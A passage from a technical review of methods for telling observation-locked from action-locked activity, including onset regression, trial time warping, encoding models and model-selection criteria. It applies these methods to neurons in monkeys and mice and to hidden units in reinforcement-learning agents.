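The slope $s$ is near 0 for an observation-locked unit, whose onset does not depend on the delay, and near 1 for an action-locked unit, whose onset comes one step later for each extra step of delay. Unit A's onset is always $d_i - 1$, so its slope is exactly 1. Unit B's slope is 0.42.

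Kase and colleagues also regressed the time from onset to movement on the reaction time. They classed a response as cue-locked if only this interval grew significantly with reaction time, movement-locked if only the interval in the first regression did, intermediate if both did, and indeterminate if neither did. Of the responses, 40.9% were movement-locked, 23.0% cue-locked, 18.9% intermediate and 17.2% indeterminate. The researchers then slowed the monkeys' reactions with a drug that causes the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In recordings made afterwards, 23.8% of responses were movement-locked and 40.8% were cue-locked.

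The second regression adds no information, because the time from onset to press is $d_i - u_i$ and its slope must therefore be $1 - s$. Kase and colleagues combined the two slopes into an index, their difference divided by their sum, which simplifies to $2s - 1$. The median index was 0.30 before the drug and −0.29 after it, so $s$ was 0.65 before and about 0.36 after. Before the drug, the distribution of the index had a single broad peak, with no gap between cue-locked and movement-locked responses. Kase and colleagues conclude that the separate categories are a product of the analysis, and that these neurons take part in many stages between seeing the light and moving.

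With artificial agents, there is a further reason to report the slope and not the category. Since the two slopes add up to 1, at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, so "indeterminate" can only mean that the data were too few or too noisy. With a million trials the error is the opposite one. A unit with a slope of 0.98 would count as intermediate, because the other slope, 0.02, would differ significantly from zero. A confidence interval for $s$ avoids both problems. Its width depends on the standard error, which is approximately

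$$\mathrm{SE}(s) \approx \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_d\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the scatter of the onsets around the line, $\sigma_d$ the spread of the delays and $n$ the number of trials. If onsets scatter by one step and delays have a spread of 1.7 steps, as in the table, about 35 trials give a standard error of 0.1. If the delays have a tenth of that spread, the same precision takes about 3,500 trials.

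A sliding template always has a best position, even on a trial in which the unit did not respond. In noise that position is random, so on average it lies in the middle of the search window. Because the window gets longer as the delay does, the slope of position against delay is about 0.5, and an unresponsive unit looks mixed. Kase and colleagues guarded against this by testing only neurons whose average activity changed significantly around the movement.

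### Warping the time axis

Some units have no clear onset, or have several in each trial. Perez, Kass and Merchant (2013), in *Trial time warping to discriminate stimulus-related from movement-related neural activity*, devised a test that uses the whole pattern of activity. They trained monkeys to tap a button in time with four evenly spaced tones, and recorded from the medial premotor areas, which lie in front of the motor cortex. Each trial had four tones and four taps, so no single onset could summarise a neuron's activity.

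1. Start with the trials aligned to the tones, and leave time $t$ as it is.
2. Construct a second time axis, $T_1$, on which the taps come at the same moments in every trial. If the taps on trial $i$ came at times $M_{i,1}$ to $M_{i,4}$ and the reference times are $L_1$ to $L_4$, stretch or compress the time between each tap and the next:

$$T_1(t) = \frac{L_{j+1}-L_j}{M_{i,j+1}-M_{i,j}}\,(t - M_{i,j}) + L_j \quad \text{for } M_{i,j} \le t \le M_{i,j+1}.$$

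3. Mix the two axes using a warping value $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$T_w(t) = w\,T_1(t) + (1-w)\,t.$$

4. For each $w$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, leave out one trial and average the others, on the warped axis, into a predicted firing rate $r_w$. Then calculate how probable the spikes of the left-out trial are under that prediction. If the spikes come at times $t_{i,1}$ to $t_{i,n_i}$, the likelihood is

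$$L_i(w) = e^{-\int r_w(t)\,dt}\,\prod_{j} r_w(t_{i,j}).$$

5. Multiply the likelihoods of all trials to get $L(w)$, and take the $w$ at which it is largest.

The formula in step 4 describes a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at a rate that varies over time. The likelihood is high when spikes fall where the predicted rate is high and few predicted spikes are missing. The test assumes that correctly aligned trials differ only by this random variation. Leaving out a trial keeps its spikes from contributing to its own prediction.

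With one cue and one press per trial, $T_1$ can be a shift that moves every press to the average delay $\bar d$, so that $T_w(t) = t - w(d_i - \bar d)$. The onset $u_i$ then moves to $u_i - w(d_i - \bar d)$, and the spread of the shifted onsets is smallest when $w$ equals the regression slope $s$. The two tests therefore agree for a unit with one sharp onset. Unit B's onsets have a spread of 0.7 steps at $w = 0$, 0.2 at $w = 0.42$, and 1.0 at $w = 1$.

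#### How strong the evidence is

The best $w$ does not show how much better it is than the alternatives. Perez and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which are ratios of the probability of the data under two hypotheses. The sensory hypothesis is that $w = 0$, so the data $D$ have probability $L(0)$. Under the motor hypothesis the probability is $L(1)$. The "complex" hypothesis allows any value of $w$, so its probability is the average of $L(w)$ between 0 and 1. The three comparisons, on a logarithmic scale, are

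$$\gamma_1 = \log_{10}\frac{p(D\mid\text{motor})}{p(D\mid\text{sensory})},\quad \gamma_2 = \log_{10}\frac{p(D\mid\text{motor})}{p(D\mid\text{complex})},\quad \gamma_3 = \log_{10}\frac{p(D\mid\text{sensory})}{p(D\mid\text{complex})}.$$

A value of 1 means the data are ten times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Perez and colleagues treat values from 1 to 2 as strong evidence and values above 2 as decisive. They class a neuron as motor if $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are both above 1, and as complex if $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are both below −1. For a sensory neuron, their methods section requires $\gamma_1$ below −1 and $\gamma_3$ above 1, but their results section has $\gamma_2$ in place of $\gamma_3$. They almost certainly intended the methods version, because $\gamma_2$ does not involve the sensory hypothesis.

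Of the 500 neurons they tested, 271 (54.2%) were motor, 153 (30.6%) sensory, 35 (7%) complex and 41 (8.2%) indeterminate. The small number of complex neurons does not contradict the broad hump that Kase and colleagues found, because the areas and tasks were different and the complex hypothesis was at a disadvantage. Its probability is spread over every $w$, so a neuron whose best $w$ is 0.9 may fit the motor hypothesis well enough to count as motor or indeterminate.

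Perez and colleagues also simulated neurons to find out when the test works. Each simulation had only five trials, with tones 650 milliseconds apart. According to their results section, the test gives appropriate answers when the timing of the taps has a standard deviation above 11 milliseconds, the neuron fires at more than 2 spikes per second, and each response lasts between 60 and 460 milliseconds. Their discussion gives the same range for the duration, but its other two limits are 9.6 milliseconds and 5 spikes per second. The two sections also conflict on strong responses, because the results section reports that the Bayes factors fall as the firing rate rises, while the discussion reports that they grow with the size of the response. An adapted version of the test therefore needs new simulations with the agent's own delays and noise.

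#### Continuous activations

The activation of an artificial unit is usually a continuous number and can be negative, so a Poisson likelihood does not apply. A Gaussian likelihood can replace it. Let $x_i(t)$ be the activation at step $t$ of trial $i$, let $\mu_{-i,w}$ be the average of the other trials on the warped axis, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. Then

$$\log L(w) = -\sum_i\sum_t\left[\frac{\big(x_i(t)-\mu_{-i,w}(T_w(t))\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi\sigma^2\right].$$

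The sum runs over the original steps, so every $w$ has to predict the same numbers. If $\sigma^2$ is the same for every $w$, the best $w$ is the one with the smallest squared error on held-out trials. Warped times often fall between steps, where one can interpolate.

For unit A, the squared errors over the nine steps from the cue to step 8 add up to 7.5 at $w = 0$ and to 0 at $w = 1$. With a noise variance of 0.25, $\gamma_1$ is $7.5/(2 \times 0.25 \times \ln 10) \approx 6.5$, which gives odds of about three million to one in favour of the motor hypothesis from five trials. These odds are far too high because the formula treats the nine steps as independent evidence. If a unit stays on once it switches on, each trial contributes only one fact, the time of the onset. Recurrent networks carry their activations forward, so this problem will be common. A better way to measure uncertainty is to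 resample whole trials with replacement many times, recompute the best $w$ each time and report how much it varies.

The steps of 0.1 cause a smaller problem. If one computes the average of $L(w)$ with the trapezium rule on that grid, the endpoint $w = 1$ alone contributes $L(1)/20$, so $\gamma_2$ can never exceed $\log_{10} 20 \approx 1.3$, however clear the data are. A finer grid raises this limit.

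### Letting the activations determine the alignment

In all three tests, the researcher chooses the two events. But a unit's activity may be timed to an event that no one recorded, such as the moment the network settles on an answer. Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020) estimate the alignment from neural activity alone in *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*. Their model gives each neuron a template, its typical activity over a trial, and gives each trial one time warp that all neurons share. They fit the templates and warps by minimising the squared error. The simplest warp shifts the trial earlier or later, a linear warp also stretches it, and more complex warps stretch some parts more than others.

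In one experiment, a monkey reached for a target after a random delay. The model had no information about the monkey's movements, but the shifts it estimated from 191 electrodes closely matched the times at which the hand began to move ($R^2 = 0.9$). Shifting the trials blurred a second group of responses, which occurred about 100 milliseconds after the target appeared. A linear warp lined up both groups because it has two adjustable numbers per trial. Aligning a population of units in an artificial agent would likewise require at least a linear warp if the population contains both cue-locked and press-locked units.

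In another experiment, rats had to press a lever twice, about 780 milliseconds apart. Aligning the trials to the first press, the second press or both revealed no rhythm in the motor cortex. Aligning them by the estimated shifts showed that many neurons fired rhythmically, six or seven times per second. These shifts were only loosely related to the interval between presses.

Flexible warps can also create patterns out of noise. Williams and colleagues simulated trials that differed only by a shift in time. Even a linear warp did slightly worse than a shift on these data, and a fully flexible warp produced a jagged template and needlessly complicated warps. They therefore estimate the warps from some of the neurons and the templates from some of the trials, then test the model on neurons and trials that were not used to fit it. The same precaution works for hidden units. If the estimated shifts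 line up the activations of a unit that was not used to estimate them, that unit shares its timing with the rest of the network. The researcher can then regress the shifts on the reaction delay to see whether this shared timing follows the cue, the press or neither.

### Event alignment in agents that watch moving dots

Wispinski and colleagues aligned activations to events in the dot-watching agents described earlier. In these agents, a convolutional layer, which scans images for local patterns, reduced the last four frames to 64 numbers. These numbers, along with the agent's previous action and reward, went into a layer of 128 LSTM units, which are recurrent units with gates that control what they store and forget. Timing can be measured only coarsely when a network runs once per frame, so the researchers trained ten agents whose networks ran three times per frame, or 180 times per simulated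 second.

When the researchers aligned trials to the start of the dots, many convolutional units held a steady activation that depended on the strength and direction of the motion. They counted these units by regressing each unit's activation on motion strength, separately for leftward and rightward dots. The relationship was significant in 75% of units: 63.3% for both directions, 7.5% for rightward motion only and 4.2% for leftward motion only. The earlier figure of about 73% for LSTM units that build up with the motion (72.9%, or 66.0% for both directions) comes from a similar regression on the change in activation after the dots appeared. The agents thus seem to measure the motion at each moment in the convolutional layer and add it up in the LSTM layer.

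Some of these units seemed to reach a threshold just before the response. The best fit was a threshold that drops during the trial, so that the agent needs less evidence to respond the longer it has waited. Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents with an ordinary layer in place of the LSTM layer. These agents learned faster, and their accuracy and response times depended on the motion in much the same way as those of the LSTM agents. But in the unit that the researchers plotted, information about the decision appeared only on the last step before the response. These agents seem to have waited for one unusually clear sample of motion and acted on it. Aligning activations to the response thus revealed a difference in mechanism that was hard to see in the agents' behaviour.

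The researchers also trained a linear classifier to predict the choice from the LSTM layer's activations at the moment of response, then applied it to earlier steps. Its prediction sometimes switched from one choice to the other during a trial. Switches were more common when the motion was weak, and they went from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. The layer therefore carried a provisional choice before the response.

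The 75% and 72.9% figures measure sensitivity to motion strength, not locking to an event. The LSTM figure is based on the change in activation between the appearance of the dots and the first full step of motion. A unit that jumped to a level set by the motion and stayed there would pass this test as easily as one that accumulated evidence. The evidence for accumulation is mostly the gradual rise in the plotted averages and the comparison with the non-recurrent agents. Wispinski and colleagues also did not count the units that approached a threshold. Regressing each unit's threshold-crossing time on the response time would show how many units are action-locked.

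### When the timing misleads

These tests all fail if the reaction delay is constant, because $L(w)$ is then flat and the regression slope is undefined. In the extreme case, the cue arrives in $o_t$ and the agent presses at $a_t$, so every unit between them changes at step $t$ and no alignment can separate the units that receive the cue from those that prepare the press. Running the network several times per frame, as Wispinski and colleagues did, helps only if the agent then takes a variable number of passes to answer. Otherwise, the experimenter has to impose random delays in one of the ways described earlier.

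Even when the delay between a cue and a press varies, it can be too short to separate the activity that each one evokes. If the response to a cue lasts four steps and the press often comes after two, the average around the press will include activity caused by the cue. Zareian and colleagues prevented this by cancelling trials with early licks. Events can also overlap because one causes the other. The dots in Wispinski and colleagues' task vanished as soon as the agent responded, so activity after the response could reflect either the action or the blank screen. When the experimenter cannot separate events in time, a regression that estimates a separate response to each event can often distinguish their effects, as the next section explains.

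A slow ramp has no single time of change. Suppose a unit starts to rise at the cue and reaches its peak at the press, at a steady rate within each trial. It reaches half its peak after half the delay, so the slope of that time against the delay is 0.5. At 10% of the peak the slope is 0.1, and at 90% it is 0.9. The same unit can therefore look observation-locked, mixed or action-locked, depending on which point the researcher counts as the onset. The slope is worth computing at several heights, because it increases with height for a ramp but stays the same for a unit that switches on abruptly.

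A unit with two separate responses, one to the cue and one to the press, can also look mixed. The template that Kase and colleagues used picks out the cue response on some trials and the press response on others, so the slope can land anywhere between 0 and 1. An intermediate $w$ doesn't describe the unit, since it aligns neither response properly. Plotting the trials sorted by delay usually shows two bands of activity, one parallel to the cue and the other to the press.

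Anticipation can make the warping test fail in a different way. Okada, Takeya and Tanaka (2022), in *Neural signals regulating motor synchronization in the primate deep cerebellar nuclei*, applied the test to monkeys that looked back and forth between two places where a target appeared in a regular rhythm. The monkeys' first eye movement came about 300 milliseconds after the target. By the tenth, they had learned the rhythm and moved 11 to 16 milliseconds before the target on average, and all the neurons seemed to follow the movement. For the second eye movement of each trial, which still lagged behind the target, one group of neurons shifted significantly towards following the target. Okada and colleagues suggest that this group represents the time at which the monkey expects the target. The warping test had counted these neurons as motor because a well-timed movement also happens at the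 expected time. This mistake is less likely in the cue-and-button task, where the cue comes at a random time, but it could easily occur with agents in games that have regular cycles.

### When an action happens and which action it is

Some signals are tied to the button press, whichever button the agent presses. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* (Kaufman, Seely and colleagues, 2016) reports this kind of signal across a population of neurons. Two monkeys reached for targets, often around virtual barriers, in at least 27 combinations of target and barriers. The researchers recorded from the motor and premotor cortex and searched for components, which are weighted sums of the neurons' activity. Their method separates components that vary mostly over time from those that also depend on the type of reach.

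In every dataset, the largest component was almost the same for every reach. On average, 94% of its variance depended on time alone. This component and the smaller ones like it made up between 49% and 77% of the variance the method captured. Nearly every neuron still responded differently to different reaches, because each neuron mixed this shared signal with others that did depend on the reach. Looking at neurons one at a time would not have revealed how large the shared signal was.

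The largest component changed abruptly about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved. To test whether this change was timed to the movement or to the go signal, Kaufman and colleagues measured when the component crossed its halfway level on each trial. The crossing times correlated with the reaction times at 0.81 when the monkeys had half a second to prepare, and at 0.83 when they had none. There would have been no correlation if the component had changed at a fixed time relative to the go signal.

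Recurrent networks trained to reproduce the monkeys' muscle activity contained the same kind of component, and 96% to 99% of its variance depended on time alone. This was partly due to the design, because the networks received a trigger input that carried no information about the type of reach. But a trained agent that has to choose between "wait" and several other actions could well develop a similar signal on its own. To check for one, the researcher can align the trials to the press and compare left presses with right presses.

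Kaufman and colleagues could not rule out that the component was a visual response to the go signal with a long and variable latency. If the movement starts only after this response, variation in the response's latency also shifts the reaction time, so the response will look action-locked even though the go signal caused it. The same could happen in an agent that takes a variable number of steps to recognise a noisy cue and then presses at once. A unit that encodes recognition of the cue would have a slope of 1, just like a unit that prepares the press. The trials described earlier, with a cue but no press, can distinguish these two kinds of unit.

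## Comparing models that predict activation from observations, actions or both

An agent playing a video game receives a frame and makes a move at every step, so its units' responses to successive events overlap. An encoding model is a regression that predicts a unit's activation from observations, actions and other variables together. It can often separate overlapping responses when aligning trials to events cannot. If its predictions get worse when the researcher removes the actions, the actions explain some of the unit's activation that the observations in the model do not.

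### Building the model

Let $x_t$ be the activation of one unit at step $t$. The model predicts it from a weighted sum of recent observations, past actions and coming actions:

$$x_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \beta^{\text{obs}}_k\, o_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta^{\text{past}}_k\, a_{t-k} + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \beta^{\text{next}}_k\, a_{t+k} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Each lag has its own coefficient. In the cue-and-button task, $o_t$ could be −1 when a left cue appears, +1 when a right cue appears and 0 on all other steps, and $a_t$ could code left and right presses the same way. A unit that responds three steps after the cue has a large $\beta^{\text{obs}}_3$, and a unit that is active two steps before the press has a large $\beta^{\text{next}}_2$. $a_t$ counts as an upcoming action because the network computes $h_t$ before it samples $a_t$. To find units that respond to cues or presses on either side,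 the researcher adds one predictor for cues and another for presses, each equal to 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for four steps from the onset of the cue and does not respond to the press. The press comes two steps after the cue on half the trials and six steps after it on the rest. Averaged across trials, the unit's activation at the moment of pressing is 0.5, which makes it look as if the unit responds to the press. The regression in effect compares activation two steps after the cue on trials with and without a press at that step. The activation is 1 either way, so the press gets a coefficient of 0. Like the alignment tests, though, the regression needs the delay between cue and press to vary.

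A model that predicts activation from a weighted sum of events can still misdescribe a unit. For example, a unit might hold the side of the cue until the press and then reset. The model can reproduce this only by adding a lasting response to the cue and subtracting a lasting response to the press, so actions seem to matter even though the unit stores only the cue. Giving the model a predictor for each variable the unit might track fixes this. For a remembered observation such as the cue, the predictor equals the cue's side from its appearance until the press. Expected reward and the number of steps since the cue also need their own predictors.

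With many lags, ordinary least squares tends to fit noise. Researchers usually add a ridge penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients, and choose the constant using the training data alone. They then score the model on episodes that they did not use to fit it:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the prediction and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Adding a predictor never lowers the $R^2$ of a least-squares fit on the training data, but adding a useless one usually lowers it on new episodes. The held-out data should consist of whole episodes, because neighbouring steps within an episode resemble each other.

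### Unique and shared contributions

The comparison takes three fits: the full model, one with observations alone and one with actions alone. The unique contribution of a group of predictors is the held-out $R^2$ that the model loses without that group, and the shared contribution is the part that either group can explain:

$$U_{\text{obs}} = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{act}}, \qquad U_{\text{act}} = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{obs}}, \qquad S = R^2_{\text{obs}} + R^2_{\text{act}} - R^2_{\text{full}}.$$

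Suppose the full model has an $R^2$ of 0.60, observations alone reach 0.50 and actions alone reach 0.45. Then 0.15 is unique to observations, 0.10 is unique to actions and 0.35 is shared. The remaining 0.40 is noise or something the model leaves out.

The shared 0.35 can't be assigned to the observations just because they come first or have the larger unique contribution. The table shows why by adding three invented, noise-free units from an agent whose cue $c$ and press $b$ correlate at 0.90, as they do when the agent is right 95% of the time.

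| Unit | $R^2$, observations | $R^2$, actions | $R^2$, full | Unique to observations | Unique to actions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Copies the cue ($c$) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Copies the press ($b$) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Signals a mismatch ($c - b$) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.90 |

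A pure cue unit and a pure press unit have the same shared contribution, 0.81, which is the squared correlation between cue and press. It measures the agent's behaviour and doesn't show whether a unit follows the cue or the press. If the experimenter reverses the rule on half the trials, as described earlier, the correlation and the shared contribution both fall to 0. The cue unit's unique contribution then rises from 0.19 to 1, although the unit has not changed. Researchers should therefore be careful when comparing unique contributions between tasks.

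The mismatch unit has a negative shared contribution because neither variable predicts its activation well alone, but the two together predict it perfectly. A researcher who fitted only the two separate models would dismiss the unit as noise.

Researchers also need to refit the model after removing a group of predictors. If they only set that group's coefficients to zero, the remaining predictors cannot adjust to explain the part of the activation that both groups can predict, and that part is attributed to the removed group.

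#### What the observation model can compute

Unique contributions depend on how flexible the predictive model is. Under the update rule $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$, every activation is a fixed function of the starting state and everything the agent has observed and done since. A sufficiently flexible model given that whole history could predict any unit perfectly. Upcoming actions would then make no unique contribution, even for a unit whose only role is to prepare the press.

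When upcoming actions do make a unique contribution, it is because the observation model is too simple to work out what the agent will do. In the task with two rules, a linear model that contains the cue and the rule but not their product cannot compute the correct button. A unit that encodes the correct button will therefore seem to encode the upcoming press, but this effect will largely disappear once the researcher adds the product. Both results are valid. The linear model tests whether the unit holds more than a weighted sum of what the agent saw, while the model with the product tests whether it holds more than the correct answer. Any claim that a unit "encodes the action" should therefore describe the observation model it was tested against.

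### Choosing between models

Held-out $R^2$ is one way to decide whether the actions earn their place in the model. There are several others, and they can disagree. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 steps of data, and adding ten action coefficients raises the $R^2$ on the training data from 0.500 to 0.502. For Gaussian noise, twice the gain in log-likelihood is

$$\Lambda = n \ln\frac{1 - R^2_{\text{obs}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{full}}} = 10{,}000 \times \ln\frac{0.500}{0.498} \approx 40.$$

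A nested test compares a model with a reduced version of itself. If the extra coefficients in the larger model are really zero, the test statistic $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and a value of 40 or more occurs about twice in 100,000 samples. A value that large is therefore strong evidence for the larger model.

Held-out likelihood also slightly favours the larger model. Ten useless coefficients would raise $\Lambda$ by about 10 on the training data and lower it by about 10 on new data, so the expected gain on 10,000 new steps is about $40 - 20 = 20$. This corresponds to an increase of 0.001 in held-out $R^2$.

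The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is $k \ln n - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of coefficients, $n$ the number of data points and $L$ the maximum likelihood. Lower values are better. With 10,000 data points, ten more coefficients add $10 \ln 10{,}000 \approx 92$ to the first term but reduce $-2\ln L$ by only 40, so the smaller model's BIC is lower by 52. This corresponds to an approximate Bayes factor of $e^{26}$, or about 200 billion to one, in favour of the smaller model.

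A full Bayes factor, which the warping test used to compare alignments, averages the likelihood over a prior distribution for the coefficients. BIC corresponds roughly to a very broad prior, under which coefficients this small would be unlikely. With a narrow prior centred on zero, its width chosen to suit these data, the Bayes factor would favour the larger model by about 3,000 to one.

| Criterion | What it can compare | Main assumptions | Choice in the example |
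|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | Any two models | New episodes resemble the training episodes but are independent of them | Larger model, barely |
| Nested test | A model and a reduced version of it | Independent steps and the right noise distribution | Larger model, decisively |
| BIC | Any two models of the same data | Independent steps, a large sample and a broad prior | Smaller model, decisively |
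| Bayes factor | Any two models of the same data | The right noise distribution and the chosen prior | Depends on the prior |

The criteria give different results because they measure different things. The nested test checks whether the effect is exactly zero, so with enough data it will detect almost any effect. With a million steps, a gain of about 0.000015 in $R^2$ would be significant at the 0.001 level. The test also cannot compare observations alone with actions alone, because neither model contains the other. For artificial agents, where data are easy to collect, it makes more sense to report the size of the unique contribution, with an interval from resampling whole episodes, and to decide in advance how large a contribution matters.

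### Movement signals across the mouse brain

Three recent studies used such models on recordings from much of the mouse brain. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, recorded 15,406 neurons in 51 regions. Their mice watched a drifting striped pattern whose speed changed at random every 50 milliseconds, and earned soya milk by licking a spout when the average speed increased. The increase came after 3 to 15.5 seconds, and licking or moving on the running wheel before then ended the trial. The mice therefore saw a long stream of varying observations while they kept still, which made it much easier to separate the effects of the stimulus from those of movement.

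For each neuron, Khilkevich and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression, which suits spike counts, with 19 predictors. The pattern's speed had a separate weight for each 50-millisecond step up to 1.5 seconds after a fluctuation. Lick preparation covered the 1.25 seconds before a lick, and lick execution covered the half-second after its onset. Other predictors included reward, pupil size, facial movement and time since the start of the pattern. They fitted the model to 90% of the data, tested it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times. Then they refitted it without the predictor being tested. To test for lick execution, they also removed facial movement and wheel movement, since these could otherwise have substituted for the lick predictor.

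A neuron counted as encoding a variable if it met two criteria. The full model's prediction of its average response had to correlate with the real response above 0.2, and the part of the prediction that the reduced model missed had to be significant across the ten fits. Any two of these fits share most of their training data, so the test may somewhat overstate significance. At least half of the neurons encoded lick execution. A smaller share encoded preparation, and 5% to 45%, depending on the region, encoded the small fluctuations in speed. The brainstem nuclei that control the mouth and tongue had no speed-encoding neurons. Speed fluctuations did not trigger consistent movements of the face or the wheel, so the speed signals in other regions are unlikely to be movement signals.

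*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these datasets, which twelve laboratories of the International Brain Laboratory collected from 139 mice. They recorded 621,733 units, including 75,708 well-isolated single neurons. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The encoding model had separate responses to left and right patterns, to the start of left and right turns, and to correct and incorrect feedback. It also included wheel speed and the probability that the pattern would appear on a given side. The researchers built each 400-millisecond response to a pattern or to feedback from five smooth bumps, which required five coefficients instead of the 20 needed for one weight per 20-millisecond step.

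Meshulam and colleagues measured the unique contribution of each group of predictors by removing the group and refitting the model. They report these contributions without significance levels because they had no convenient way to work out what size to expect by chance. Correct feedback made the largest average contribution, only 0.0086 of a neuron's variance. The mice licked up the water as soon as it arrived, so the researchers could not tell whether the feedback signal reflected the reward (an observation) or the licking (an action).

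A simpler test of significance compared trials that differed in one variable and matched in the others. By this test, 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right patterns in the first 100 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and 4% distinguished left from right choices in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. In a decoding analysis, a regression could read the speed of the wheel from neural activity in 163 of 201 regions. It could also read the side of the pattern from many regions, but this analysis did not control for the choice, so some of those regions may encode only the choice.

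The 0.5% and the 5–45% that Khilkevich and colleagues found measure different things, so they may not conflict. A neuron could respond strongly to the pattern and still not distinguish left from right, or it could cover a part of the visual field where the pattern never appeared. The speed study's longer response window and different significance criteria may also have raised its count.

In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (2025), Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues predicted the activity of more than 50,000 neurons in mice from video. Cameras filmed the animals' faces and paws at 300 frames per second as the mice heard tones, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. The team compared predictions from the positions of the nose, tongue and jaw, from a 16-number summary of each frame learned by a neural network, and from the raw video,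 using a network trained to predict the activity. The 16-number summary explained 17.6% of the variance in the medulla, the part of the brainstem that controls the face and mouth, and 10.4% in the midbrain.

The choice of method greatly changed how much variance was explained, but not the ranking of brain areas. On average, the summary explained 155% more variance than the three tracked positions, and the network trained on raw video explained 330% more. An analysis with only the tracked positions would have missed most of the movement signal in the video, and if the model had also included the tones, some of that signal could have been attributed to them. The reverse error is also possible. The video models did not include the tones, so the variance they explained includes anything a mouse's movements share with what it heard or decided, and is not the unique contribution of movement. Some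 neurons with reliable responses were still hard to predict from the video, and their activity suggested that they followed the tones.

Wang and colleagues also shifted the video in time relative to the neural activity. If later frames predict a neuron's activity best, the activity leads the movement, as a command would. If earlier frames predict it best, the activity follows the movement, as feedback from the body would. Neurons in the medulla showed a strong bias towards later frames. Comparing $\beta^{\text{next}}$ with $\beta^{\text{past}}$ in the encoding model is the same test.

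These researchers thus found movement signals almost everywhere they looked, including areas that textbooks describe as sensory. The reason may be partly biological, since moving also changes arousal and produces sensations from the skin and muscles. A software agent with no body lacks these effects, and its architecture determines whether its last action reaches every unit. Researchers should still include actions in the model, even if they only want to study observations. A statistically significant effect can also be small. In Meshulam and colleagues' data, more than half the neurons in most regions correlated with some tracked body movement, yet their encoding model explained little of the typical neuron's variance.

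### Odour history and future moves in artificial agents

Researchers have rarely run the full comparison on artificial agents, but some have run parts of it. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent agents to find the source of an odour in shifting wind. At each step, the agent sensed the wind and the local odour, and chose how sharply to turn and how fast to move. The odour arrived in scattered puffs, so the agent had to remember when it had last smelled something.

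Singh and colleagues regressed the activity of the 64 recurrent units on running averages of past odour. The weights in these averages shrink exponentially with age, so a single window length replaces a separate coefficient for every lag. The best window was about 7 steps (0.3 seconds) for odour concentration and about 47 steps (1.9 seconds) for how often the agent met a puff. Averaged over five agents, $R^2$ was 0.91 for concentration and 0.59 for encounter frequency.

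The $R^2$ of 0.91 is strong evidence that the network keeps a history of odour, but it comes from observations alone. The agents surged upwind when they smelled the plume and circled when they had lost it, so odour history also predicts their movements. In a model that included both observations and actions, the two would share some of the 0.91. The agents received no copy of their last action, but turning changes the direction of the wind relative to the agent's head, so the network could recover some information about its turns from the wind.

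To check whether these histories matter for behaviour, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agent's actions. Its accuracy was 10–18% higher with the odour averages, the time since the last puff and the agent's heading than with current sensations alone. They caution that their estimates of each variable's importance are approximate because the variables are correlated. The classifier received these variables and not the activations, so the result shows that the agent's behaviour depends on more than its current input, but not which units carry the extra information.

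Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether an agent's activations help predict its future actions. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, then trained predictors of an agent's next five moves. A baseline predictor received the current board and the current move, and a second predictor also received the agent's inner state. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. Unlike in an encoding model, the activation is a predictor here and the future actions are the target, but the gain over the baseline still measures a unique contribution, in this case that of the inner state.

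For MuZero, an agent that plans by searching ahead in a learned model of the game, the inner state raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. However, this inner state was the sequence of moves and boards that MuZero had explored most during its search, not a set of hidden units. Such a sequence is close to a written plan.

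The gains were moderate for the two agents whose inner states were activations: DRC, the kind of recurrent network in which Taufeeque and colleagues found plans, and IMPALA, here a convolutional network with no memory. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The IMPALA result shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Because the agent has no memory, its activations are a fixed function of the board, which the baseline predictor already had. They cannot have added any information, only the results of computation that the baseline had not learned to do from 50,000 examples. That computation could produce a plan or just a better description of the walls and boxes. A better test would be to give the baseline more data or a larger network and see whether the gain persists.

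The inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not help predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. Chung and colleagues think this is because the square had no effect on reward, so the agents may not have represented it.

### Testing populations instead of units

Encoding models usually treat one unit at a time. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the pattern of activity across a whole layer between situations. For each pair of conditions $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes the similarity of the average activity vectors, $S_{ij} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_i \cdot \bar{\mathbf{x}}_j$. A second matrix $T$ contains the similarities of the same conditions according to some variable, such as the agent's posture. One measure of how well the two matrices match is the centred kernel alignment,

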